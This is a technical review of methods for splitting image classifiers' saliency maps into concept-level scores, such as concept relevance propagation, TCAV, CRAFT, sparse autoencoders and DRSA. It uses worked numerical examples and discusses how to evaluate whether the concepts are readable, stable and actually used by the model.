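*s*ₘ = (*u*ₘ − *u*′ₘ) × ∫₀¹ *d*ₘ · ∇*h*(*a*′ + α(*a* − *a*′)) dα

*s*ᵣ = ∫₀¹ (*r* − *r*′) · ∇*h*(*a*′ + α(*a* − *a*′)) dα

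The changes in the concepts and the residual add up to the whole change in activations, *a* − *a*′. By the same argument as for pixels,

Σ*ₘ* *s*ₘ + *s*ᵣ = *h*(*a*) − *h*(*a*′)

In a full layer, the sum also runs over all positions. If *a*′ holds the activations for a black image, the scores add up to the same total as an ordinary Integrated Gradients map with a black baseline. But the individual scores also depend on the choice of a straight path through the activations, which is generally not the path the activations would follow as the photograph brightened from black.

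Completeness is little evidence that the concepts are good. Even an empty list of concepts satisfies the equation, because the residual then receives the entire score. A developer who leaves out the residual's score hides how much the named parts fail to explain. In the example, the residual is −2 out of a total of 3, which is too large to ignore.

The choice of one direction can also change another concept's score. If the direction for ears were (0, 1, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0), the same activations would contain 4 units of stripes and −1 of ears. The scores would be 6 for stripes, −1 for ears and −2 for the residual. They still add up to 3, but ears now seem to be evidence against a cat. Because the scores add up with either direction, we need experiments on the network to support the choice.

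### Is the location enough?

For some purposes, splitting a saliency map only gives people more to read. Selvaraju and colleagues could suspect that their network was using gender to tell doctors from nurses without knowing what it detected in a hairstyle. Pazzani and colleagues criticize heat maps but agree that the maps help developers notice when a classifier uses irrelevant regions.

*PulmoX-Net*, a paper on classifying chest X-rays, describes such a check. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for X-rays that the model had classified correctly, and found that 9 showed attention to visible artefacts. If a map highlights a marker at the edge of an X-ray, a developer has reason to investigate, whichever property of the marker the model detected.

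Splitting a map also gives people more to examine. Olah and colleagues estimate that a person would need hours to go through all the channels that slightly affect one output. A developer might sensibly start with an ordinary map and split it only where several properties appear in the same place, as they do on the foxes' ears in the previous section.

### Interactions between concepts

Concept scores can't show how the concepts work together. Suppose stripes and ears are both fully present, with amounts of 1, and the baseline contains neither. One network recognises the cat from either feature, and another needs both:

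| Network | Output with both | Stripes only | Ears only | Integrated Gradients scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: min(1, *u*₁ + *u*₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both are needed: *u*₁ · *u*₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The two networks have the same scores, but removing the stripes has no effect on the first network and reduces the second's output to zero. Scoring each pair of concepts would distinguish the networks, but even ten concepts form 45 pairs. Interacting pixels cause the same difficulty, and replacing pixels with concepts does not remove it.

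Olah and colleagues acknowledge that interactions can make scores depend on the path. They consider attribution between adjacent layers well founded because the mapping between them is essentially linear. Over longer distances, they found attribution from the output to high-level features much more consistent than attribution to the input, though they report this from experience rather than measurement.

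If a network ends in global average pooling and one fully connected layer, the class score is exactly linear in the last feature maps. Concepts at that layer don't interact in the class score, so every integration path, straight or curved, gives the same concept scores. The interactions happen in earlier layers instead. If the network detects a cat's face only when it finds ears and whiskers together, a split at the last layer may show a single "face" concept without showing that it depends on both.

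### Names that mislead

Naming a part makes it easier to discuss, but the name may be misleading. Olah and colleagues found several "floppy ear" detectors in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, that seemed to respond to different degrees of droopiness, lengths and surroundings. Calling them all "floppy ear" hides those differences. They also found neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, for which any single name would be wrong. They prefer to represent a feature with pictures, which the viewer has to interpret but which don't reduce the feature to a word.

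*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) points out that channels and concepts don't match one to one. In its comparison of existing methods for pairing them, the channel with the highest matching score was not always the best choice, and the best choice varied from image to image. Naming channels can also leave out an important concept. In one example from Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM correctly highlighted a door, but the channels that detected doors fell below the threshold for receiving a name, so the list of concepts omitted doors.

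Even a network that predicts a named concept correctly may be relying on something else in the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) computed Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps for concepts such as "bill shape" and "wing pattern", using images where the networks had predicted the concepts correctly. The maps consistently highlighted areas outside the bill or the wing. The networks may have learned that certain bills go with certain plumage, or the maps may be misleading, since both methods have known faults. A misleading name is arguably worse than an unlabelled bright patch, because a reader who sees "bill shape" has less reason to check what the network used.

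### Should the model be interpretable instead?

Rudin's objection applies to any explanation added to a finished network, whether or not it splits the score. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the network's calculation completely, nobody would need the network. An explanation that matches only partly must be wrong somewhere, and users can't easily tell where. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin therefore wants developers to build models that people can understand without an added explanation.

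Rudin's example for images is a network that stores parts of training photographs as prototypes. The network compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to get each class score. For a clay-colored sparrow, the prototypes include a head, a throat and some feathers. The similarities are terms in the network's own calculation, so there is no residual at that stage. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from, though harder to train. Rudin also expects accurate, interpretable models to exist in many fields, arguing that limited data usually allow many different models to perform almost equally well.

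Achtibat and colleagues reply that interpretable designs need special architectures, labels or training, and don't help explain the ordinary networks already in wide use. Prototypes also don't fully show what mattered. Rudin writes that one prototype "seems to be comparing" the bird's head with a typical head, but this doesn't tell us whether the network compares their colour, shape or markings. The case for an interpretable design is strongest when a hospital is commissioning a new system and can choose how to build it. A developer looking for a fault in an existing classifier doesn't have that choice. For that job, a map split into parts, with the unexplained remainder reported, is more useful than a single heatmap.

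## How can a map be split by concept?

A developer can split a saliency map by the network's own channels, by concepts that a person defines, or by patterns that an algorithm finds in the activations. The choice affects what each part means, who has to name it, and whether the parts' scores add up to the class score.

### Naming single channels

Channels are the simplest parts because the network already has them. Selvaraju and colleagues gave names to the last convolutional channels of a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes. They used Network Dissection, a method by David Bau and colleagues that needs photographs in which concepts such as "shelf" have outlines. As Kuroki and Yamasaki describe it, the method compares the region where a channel is highly active with the outlined region:

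overlap = (area inside both regions) / (area inside at least one of them)

A channel gets the concept's name if the overlap exceeds a threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues set it at 0.05, which is lenient. Suppose a channel is highly active over 40,000 pixels, the shelves cover 50,000, and the two regions share 5,000. The overlap is 5,000/85,000, or about 0.059, so the channel gets the name "shelf" even though seven eighths of its active region is outside the shelves.

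The ranking by Grad-CAM weight in the previous section used these names, and there book and shelf detectors supported "bookstore". For "waterfall", the important names included "water" and "stratified". When the network wrongly predicted a rope bridge in a scene without any rope, the important names included "water" and "bridge", so the mistake is understandable. But the list doesn't show where in the image each channel responded.

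### Following one channel back to the pixels

Concept Relevance Propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, gives each channel a contribution and a map. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back layer by layer. If unit *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ, its input *i* receives

(*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

where *a*ᵢ is the input's activation and *w*ᵢⱼ the weight between them. If a unit with relevance 6 gets 2 from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 4 to the first and 2 to the second.

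To isolate one channel, the program stops at a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all the other channels to zero, and continues to the pixels. The fractions in the formula depend only on activations and weights, so they are the same for every channel. The maps for all the channels therefore add up, pixel by pixel, to the ordinary LRP map, and the sum of one channel's map is that channel's contribution. (The total can differ from the class score, because the constants that networks add to their weighted sums may absorb some relevance.)

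A user still has to work out what a channel detects, usually by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead select the images in which it has the most relevance for a particular class, since a network can respond strongly to something it hardly uses. In a VGG-16, several channels that seemed to respond to white strokes mattered mostly for written characters. One of them, channel 361, helped the network recognise safes, mops and whistles from watermarks on the photographs. The channel also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs, which are legitimate evidence, so no single name would fit it in every class.

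Channels with similar activations can also have opposite effects. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that all responded to buttons or keys:

| Channel | What its images show | Effect on "remote control" | Effect on "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| 357 | Keyboard keys | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
| 446 | Both round and angular buttons | Close to none | Close to none |

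An ordinary saliency map adds these effects together wherever the buttons are.

The program can select channels in more than one layer, which shows which earlier channels contribute to a late one. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, one late channel seemed to represent "animal on branch". Its relevance came from earlier channels for horizontal wood, a knobbly brown texture and colourful feathers.

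### Concepts that a person supplies

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) lets a developer ask about a concept without knowing which channels detect it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced the method with the example of testing whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score.

The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The program runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept direction, *v*, is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped side. For each zebra photograph, the program then computes the slope of the class score along this direction:

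*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

Here *a* is the photograph's activations and *h* is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive slope.

Even a random set of pictures produces a direction, so the method includes a significance test. It repeats the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keeps the concept only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test ruled out "dotted" as an explanation for zebras at one layer where the concept had scored highly.

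TCAV can test a concept using a small collection of pictures. With 30 pictures per concept from an image search, it showed that "arms" mattered more to GoogLeNet's "dumbbell" class than the other concepts tested. TCAV also showed that a network grading eye disease counted a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease towards the "mild" grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor who reviewed the result wanted it to give these aneurysms less weight.

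However, TCAV doesn't split a class score or mark where the stripes are. The slope measures how the class score would change if the photograph had slightly more of the concept, so a photograph without any stripes can still have a large slope for "striped". The final score also ignores the size of the slopes. A concept that barely raises the zebra score in every photograph gets 1, while one that raises it a lot in 80 per cent of them and lowers it in the rest gets 0.8.

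### Names from a vision-language model

CE-FAM, a 2025 method by Kuroki and Yamasaki, uses words instead of the example pictures and adds a map. It gets the words with the help of CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers so that an image and a description that fits it get similar lists.

The program averages each feature map of the image classifier over its positions, at several layers, and joins the averages into one long list, *z*. A small added network, *t*, learns to turn *z* into the list that CLIP would produce for the same image. The classifier itself doesn't change. The score for a concept such as "blue feather" is then

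*S* = *t*(*z*) · *e*

where *e* is CLIP's list for the words "a photo of blue feather". To locate the concept, the program runs Grad-CAM with *S* in place of the class score, so the weight of each channel is the average gradient of *S*. It does this at each layer and prefers the layer whose most important channels affect *S* most.

This map shows where the added network finds evidence of a blue feather, but not whether the classifier uses it. The added network learns to imitate CLIP, so it may draw on activations that have no effect on the prediction. The program therefore measures the concept's contribution in a separate step. It replaces the 20 channels that matter most to the concept, one by one, with an average value and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A rise counts as a negative contribution.

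For a photograph of a jay, "blue feather" made the largest contribution. In another case, a ResNet-50 misclassified an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch, and "yellow" made a large negative contribution to the score for "indigo bunting". These contributions don't have to add up to a particular total, because two concepts may share many of the same 20 channels, and the shared channels count in full toward each.

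Users don't need labelled pictures, but they have to choose the words, and Kuroki and Yamasaki warn that a long list adds noise from irrelevant concepts. CLIP also tends to respond to the most prominent parts of an image and can miss finer details, and CE-FAM inherits this weakness.

### Factorising crops of photographs

With CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, the user doesn't have to think of the concepts beforehand. The program gathers photographs that the network assigns to one class, whether rightly or wrongly, and cuts crops from them. It records each crop's activations, averaged over positions, as a row of a table *A*. It then looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is close to *A*:

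minimise ½ ‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖², with *U* ≥ 0 and *W* ≥ 0

Each column of *W* is a concept direction, and each row of *U* lists the amounts of the concepts in one crop. Take three crops and three channels:

| Crop | Activations | Amount of (1, 1, 0) | Amount of (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 3, 2) | 1 | 2 |

Two directions reproduce all three crops exactly. No amount can be negative, so each crop is a sum of the concepts present in it, and one concept can't cancel another. The user decides what each direction means by looking at the crops with the largest amounts of it. For a ResNet-50's "chain saw" class, the directions seemed to stand for the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

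If a concept is hard to interpret, the program can take the 10% of crops where it is most present and factorise their activations at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues reason that late layers merge different things that belong to the same class, which an earlier layer may still keep separate.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and records how the class score varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the average variance that remains when all other concepts are held fixed, divided by the total variance. If the score is the sum of two equally important concepts, each has an index of 0.5. If it is their product, each index is 4/7, and the two add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. Unlike the Integrated Gradients scores in the previous section, these indices distinguish the sum from the product. But they have no sign, so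 they can't show whether a concept raises or lowers the class score.

CRAFT also draws a map for each concept by applying Grad-CAM or another attribution method to the concept's amount. This is difficult because the amounts come from a numerical search rather than a formula. CRAFT computes the gradient from the conditions that hold at the search's solution, which avoids backpropagating through every step. The map shows which pixels contributed to the amount of "blade", and a separate number measures how much blades matter to the class. The maps therefore don't add up to an ordinary saliency map for "chain saw".

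### Learning a larger set of features

A sparse autoencoder can learn thousands of directions from a whole image collection instead of a handful from one class. It has two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations, *a*, into a longer list of feature amounts, *z*, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them:

*z* = σ(*W*ᵀ*a* + *b*), *â* = *Dz* + *b*′

Each column of *D* is a direction. The function σ sets most amounts to zero, for example by keeping only the *K* largest. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

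‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ × (a penalty for using many features)

often with an extra term that stops features from falling permanently silent.

The penalty can make the autoencoder leave out part of the activation that affects the prediction. In the previous section's example, three channels had activations (4, 3, 1), with 3 units of stripes, 1 of ears, and a residual of (0, 0, 1). If the penalty is λ times the sum of the amounts, adding a third feature to capture the residual would reduce the squared error from 1 to 0 but raise the penalty from 4λ to 5λ. When λ is above 1, leaving the residual out therefore gives a lower total loss, even though the residual contributed −2 to a total score of 3. The autoencoder is trained without the class score, so whether it keeps a feature depends on how much activation the feature explains, not on how much it affects the prediction.

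*Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) trains two autoencoders on a vision transformer. One learns 8,192 features from the image patches, with 12 active at each patch. The other learns 2,048 features from the representation of the whole image, with 64 active. A third component learns to predict each image feature from the patch features, using only a few positive weights. It might link an image feature for "street" to patch features for cars, pedestrians and a crosswalk, each with its own map.

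In this system, the class score is a weighted sum of the image features, so the features' contributions add up exactly to the score, apart from a constant. But the score comes from a new classifier trained on those features, so the contributions explain that classifier, which may reach its predictions differently from the one a developer already has.

Autoencoder features also come without names. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reserves some features for concepts the user chooses, such as "beard" or "eyes" in photographs of faces. A vision-language model labels whether each concept is present, and a segmentation model outlines it. The reserved features learn to predict both the label and the outline from the network's activations. A second set of features then learns, without labels, to reconstruct what the first set missed. Together, the two sets include the user's concepts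 and account for much of the rest of the layer. However, the network doesn't necessarily use a concept just because it can be predicted from the activations.

### Choosing parts for their effect on the output

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, bring the class score into the search for parts. They give every position in a layer two lists of numbers. One is its activations, *a*, and the other, *c*, describes how the output responds to them. For gradient times input, *c* is simply the gradient. If the columns of *U*ₖ are perpendicular directions of length one that span part *k*, the part's relevance is

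*R*ₖ = (*U*ₖᵀ*a*) · (*U*ₖᵀ*c*)

When the parts together cover the whole layer and are perpendicular to one another, their relevances add up to the original total.

The first method, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the directions with the highest average relevance. These are the leading eigenvectors of the average of *ac*ᵀ + *ca*ᵀ, which a standard program can compute directly. Ordinary principal component analysis uses only the activations, so it can pick a direction that varies a lot but has no effect on the class.

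The most relevant direction can mix concepts. Suppose a wall channel has activation 4 and gradient 0, and a stripe channel has activation 3 and gradient 1. The total relevance is 3, all of it from stripes. If every photograph had these values, PRCA would choose the direction (1, 2)/√5, which includes the wall channel even though the network doesn't use it. That direction gets a relevance of 4 and the remainder gets −1, so the scores still add up to 3.

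The second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the layer into several parts at once. It maximises

*M*⁰·⁵ over parts of [*M*² over photographs of max(0, *R*ₖ)]

where *Mᵖ* is a power mean: raise the values to the power *p*, average them, and take the *p*-th root. The inner mean favours parts that matter a great deal in a few photographs. Relevances of 8 and 0 give 5.7, while 4 and 4 give only 4. The outer mean favours an even division between the parts, since values of 5 and 5 give 5, while 9 and 1 give 4. Together they push different patterns into different parts.

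For the class "basketball" in a VGG-16, DRSA produced four maps, which Chormai and colleagues describe as the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Each part combines many directions, so these names summarize what the maps highlight. To find the parts for a class, DRSA used 500 training photographs and 20 random positions from each.

They also applied DRSA to six kinds of butterfly. One part responded to white dots, which appear on both monarchs and admirals, and another to the orange and black texture found only on monarchs. A single map for "monarch" would mark the wings for either feature, without distinguishing the shared one from the one unique to monarchs.

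### Integrated Gradients on internal features

Integrated Gradients can score any of these parts the same way it scores pixels. For a sparse autoencoder, the previous section's formula for concept scores applies, with the features as concepts and the reconstruction error as the residual.

The calculation takes little compute. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps needs 50 gradient computations, however many features there are. In a vision transformer with 196 patches and 12 active features at each, switching off the active features one at a time would take 2,352 runs. Zero is arguably a better baseline for features than for pixels, because a feature at zero is inactive. But setting all the features to zero at once may produce activations that no photograph would cause.

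Chormai and colleagues turn a feature's score into a map by applying Integrated Gradients a second time, from the feature to the pixels. An exact calculation would need a full path of gradients at every step of another path. They avoid this by treating the feature's score as a fixed multiple of its amount. If a feature has an amount of 3 and a score of 4.5, the multiple is 1.5, and the program attributes 1.5 times the amount to the pixels.

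This shortcut preserves the total but not the score of each pixel. Take two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both equal to 1, with a baseline of zero. Let the first feature be *x*₁ · *x*₂, the second *x*₂, and the class score the product of the two features:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for the first feature | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Map for the second feature | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sum of the two maps | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
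| Ordinary Integrated Gradients map | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

With LRP or gradient times input, the maps of the parts do add up to the original at every pixel.

Researchers who study language models also have to choose which parts to score. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) looks for circuits, the small subnetworks that cause a particular behaviour. Earlier circuits consisted of neurons or attention heads, which often respond to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues build theirs from finer features that people can interpret, so a person can read through a circuit and remove any feature that is irrelevant to the task. Integrated Gradients is suited to scoring these features, with the model's activations on a contrasting sentence as the baseline. Arora and colleagues' trained ranking of a language model's components, described earlier, is a similar approach.

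### Comparing the methods

| Method | Source of the parts | Do the scores add up? | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM with named channels | Single channels | No, it ranks weights | Photographs with outlined concepts |
| Concept Relevance Propagation | Single channels | Yes, at every pixel, to the LRP map | Photographs to illustrate each channel, and names |
| TCAV | A person's example pictures | No, it measures slopes | Examples of each concept and random pictures |
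| CE-FAM | A list of words | No | The words, CLIP and unlabelled training images |
| CRAFT | Crops from one class | No, it measures variance | Photographs of the class, and names |
| Sparse autoencoder with Integrated Gradients | Features learned from many images | Yes in total, if the residual has a score | A large image collection, and names |
| DRSA | Subspaces chosen for relevance | Yes, but with Integrated Gradients only in total | Photographs of the class, the number of parts, and names |

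A developer who suspects that a network relies on stripes can test the idea with TCAV and a few dozen pictures. Someone with no suspicion needs a method that finds parts automatically, and must then inspect them and decide what each represents. Measuring how much of one prediction came from stripes calls for scores that add up, which favours Concept Relevance Propagation, DRSA or an autoencoder whose residual the developer also reports.

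## Are the parts readable, stable and used by the model?

Even if the scores add up, a part called "stripes" may not respond to stripes. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used two collections of photographs that people had already labelled, one with 312 attributes of birds, such as a spotted breast, and the other with 80 kinds of everyday object. They trained sparse autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on image representations from CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used vision models.

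For each attribute, they looked for the feature whose activity best matched the labels, as measured by F1. Suppose 100 birds have a striped belly, and a feature is active for 80 birds, 60 of them striped. Then 75 per cent of the birds it is active for are striped, and it is active for 60 per cent of all the striped birds, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A perfect match would give 1.

Allowing up to three features per attribute improved the matches, so one attribute often spreads over several features. For example, Klotz and colleagues describe "striped belly" splitting into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. But their method counts an attribute as present if any of its features is active, so that pair would also match a bird with a striped back and a plain belly. The method can combine features that each cover different cases of a concept, such as striped sparrows and striped woodpeckers,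 but it can't represent a concept that requires two features at once.

Even with three features, the autoencoders matched the attributes much less well than linear classifiers trained on the same representations with the labels. The autoencoders therefore did not isolate all the information about the attributes that the representations contained.

A good match can also be a coincidence. If striped birds usually sit on branches, a branch feature will match "striped belly" quite well. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to change one attribute at a time. After checks, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, with one kind of object removed from one scene in each pair. A feature for striped bellies should switch on when the editor adds the stripes and off when it removes them. Features from trained autoencoders tended to respond in the right direction,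 while those from untrained ones scored close to zero.

With TopK autoencoders, a common type, larger dictionaries of features matched bird attributes better, up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. The edits are also imperfect, since reviewers in a blind recheck rejected about a tenth of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed. The autoencoders worked on a single representation of the whole image, so the results don't show whether a feature's map would cover the belly.

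### Can anyone tell what a feature responds to?

A feature can be readable without matching any listed attribute. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short description of a feature predicts where it will be active. They cut images into a 4 × 4 grid and had one model describe each cell. A language model read the descriptions for five images that strongly activated the feature, along with the activity in each cell, and guessed the concept. It then used this guess to predict the activity in ten other images, half of them random. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

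The study covers 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection. Each autoencoder had 12,288 features:

| Type of autoencoder | Features active per patch | Share of variation reproduced (*R*²) | Average prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | About 6,100 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | About 2,400 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | About 100 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

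All three types reproduced the activations well, but most of their features were hard to describe. The result is less damning than it seems, because two of the types were hardly sparse. An explanation with thousands of active features per patch is unreadable even if each feature has a clear meaning, whereas the autoencoders of Benou and Riklin Raviv in the previous section used only 12. The type with the fewest active features scored best. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no agreed way to choose the number of active features, so the number of concepts in an image depends partly on a setting.

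Poor descriptions may also explain some of the low scores. A cell that covers a sixteenth of a photograph can be too coarse to isolate a thin ring around a bird's eye, and the guessed concepts were mostly generic. A separate score for whether a feature responds to similar-looking images did not correlate with the prediction score, so a developer who picks an autoencoder by one measure may get a poor result on the other.

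Chiaburu and colleagues also ran a survey in which 16 people described two features and predicted their activity. Most people recognised the features as "branches" and "water". Their average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across 14 images, people and the language model tended to do well on the same images (correlation 0.62, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Because the survey covered only two features, it is weak evidence that an automatic score can be trusted for thousands.

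Readable parts may still not help people more than a plain map does. Pazzani and colleagues' experiment with labelled arrows and Adebayo and colleagues' test of named concepts both support naming the property, but neither tested a map that a program had split into parts. People wrote the labels on the arrows, and the concept test used names chosen in advance, whereas an autoencoder's features may not match the names they get.

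### Chance matches and repeat runs

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people and found spots that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested so many spots that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

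The number of comparisons is large here too, about 1.3 million for 4,096 features and 312 bird attributes. Klotz and colleagues found that even an untrained autoencoder matched the attributes better as its dictionary grew, so they subtracted its score from the trained one's. One popular measure barely distinguished trained autoencoders from random activity, and another rated the untrained autoencoder higher than the trained ones.

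Their baseline is an untrained autoencoder attached to a trained vision model. Checking for the salmon problem also requires the reverse, a trained autoencoder attached to a network with random weights. If that also yields neat features for edges and patches of colour, the features may describe the photographs rather than anything the network learned.

Another simple check is to train the autoencoder again and compare the features it learns. Chiaburu and colleagues cite a paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose whose title gives its result, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Different features can change the scores in a split map, because those scores depend on the choice of directions. In the earlier example with stripes and ears, changing one direction moved the score for ears from 0.5 to −1. If two training runs gave such different scores, the developer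 would have no reason to report either one as the contribution of ears. An average quality score can't replace the comparison of features, because it can stay the same between runs even when the individual features change.

### One concept in several pieces

A feature for grass should be active all over a lawn, but its map often has holes, and neighbouring patches of the same lawn activate different features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the training objective, which treats every patch separately, so shuffling an image's patches would not change the training loss.

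If two features, *A* and *B*, reproduce grass equally well, four patches of grass in a row could be represented as *A*, *A*, *A*, *A* or as *A*, *B*, *A*, *B*. Both solutions have one active feature per patch and the same error, so training an ordinary autoencoder doesn't favor the first, even though its map would be far easier to read.

The proposed repair, Spatial-SAE, adds a cost for differences between neighbours:

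(μ/2) × Σ ‖*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring patches *i* and *j*

Here *s*ᵢ lists the feature amounts in patch *i*, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. If every amount is 1, the penalty is zero for the first solution and 3μ for the second, where each of the three neighbouring pairs has a squared difference of 2. Some content does change from one patch to the next, such as the edge of a lawn or an eye, which may fill only one patch. A second group of features handles these local details, and its penalty favours contrast between neighbours.

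On artificial data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than an ordinary autoencoder in 96 per cent of comparisons. Mencattini and colleagues then tested it on DINOv2, using photographs in which people had outlined objects and surfaces. For each class, they calculated the best single feature's F1 score as a percentage of a trained linear classifier's score. With TopK, this figure rose from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent. A language model also rated the maps as clearer and the features as more consistent, but no people rated them.

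The gain comes with worse reconstruction. The ordinary autoencoder's *R*² was higher by 0.11 for content that varies slowly across the image and by 0.37 for content that changes from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues consider this acceptable because they think concepts mostly lie in the slow variation. That is reasonable for lawns and ceilings, but the lost detail may include features a birdwatcher needs, such as the faint ring around a vireo's eye.

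How solid the maps look is also a poor way to judge the method, because the encoder estimates a patch's smooth features only from its neighbours. A hole in the map may therefore be filled in because the surrounding patches suggest grass, even if the network did not represent grass at that spot.

### Active in one place, caused in another

The brightest patch in a feature's map may be unrelated to why the feature is active, because a vision transformer's representation of a patch of bare floor can carry information about something across the room.

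Suppose a floor patch takes 90 per cent of its content from a patch showing pills and 10 per cent from itself, while the pill patch takes half from each. If the pills supply 10 units of a feature and the floor supplies none, the floor patch ends up with 9 units and the pill patch with 5. The map is brightest on the floor, even though repainting the floor would change nothing and removing the pills would reduce both amounts to zero.

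Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a feature like this in CLIP and called it "Despair". In one picture it was most active on a patch of background, but tracing the activity back to the input pointed to spilled pills. By their account, the feature needs both the pills and a frowning face. Someone looking only at the active patch could not have told what the feature meant.

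Like CRAFT, their method applies an ordinary attribution method to the amount of the feature present. They checked the results with an insertion test, adding patches of the photograph to a blank image. The feature recovered faster when they added the patches ranked highest by attribution than when they added the patches where it was most active. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for attention did best, ahead of Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient. Like other insertion tests, this one uses images unfamiliar to the model, so it is better evidence for the ranking of patches than for their exact scores.

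Most features are not this misleading. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and looked for those whose active patches did not match the patches that caused the activity. Such features were rare before layer 9 and made up about 14 per cent at layer 22. They acknowledge that the judgement is subjective, but the trend makes sense because patches have been through more mixing by the later layers.

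A developer who splits a map by feature should therefore say which of two kinds of map it is. One plots how much of the feature is present at each patch, which shows where the network stores the information. The other traces that amount back to the pixels, which shows what produced it but has the weaknesses of the attribution method used.

### Removing a feature, and what the residual hides

Klotz et al. and Han et al. both changed the picture and observed the effect on the feature. Neither experiment checked whether that effect changed a class score. A network may represent stripes perfectly without using them to recognise cats, so to test whether it uses a feature, a developer has to change the feature itself and observe the output.

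With the notation of the earlier sections, *a* is the activation, *h* the rest of the network, and *u*ₘ*d*ₘ the part of *a* that belongs to one concept. The effect of removing the concept is

*h*(*a*) − *h*(*a* − *u*ₘ*d*ₘ)

Everything else, including the residual, stays the same. To add the concept to a photograph that lacks it, we run the network on *a* + *td*ₘ for some amount *t*. Large changes can create activations that no photograph would cause, so it helps to repeat the test with a random direction of the same length. If removing "stripes" lowers the cat score no more than removing a random direction does, the name "stripes" doesn't help explain the score.

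If either stripes or ears are enough for the network to recognize a cat, as in one of the earlier toy networks, only removing both together would show that it uses them.

Researchers have used such interventions widely on language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), adding the output of selected neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The channel replacements in CE-FAM are a modest version of the same test for images, because they measure how far the predicted probability falls.

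The residual needs its own test. An *R*² of 0.99 sounds as if almost nothing is missing, but it measures how much of the activations' variation the autoencoder reproduces, not how much of the prediction. Suppose an activation differs from its average by 9.95 along a direction the autoencoder reproduces and by 1 along a direction it misses. The autoencoder has captured 99 per cent of the squared difference. If the class score rises by 0.1 per unit along the first direction and by 1 per unit along the second, then:

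| | Difference from average | Effect on the score per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced part | 9.95 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| Residual | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The missing 1 per cent accounts for half the change in the score. At an *R*² of 0.89, the lowest in Chiaburu and colleagues' study, the residual is typically about a third as long as the activation's difference from the average, so it could affect the score much more.

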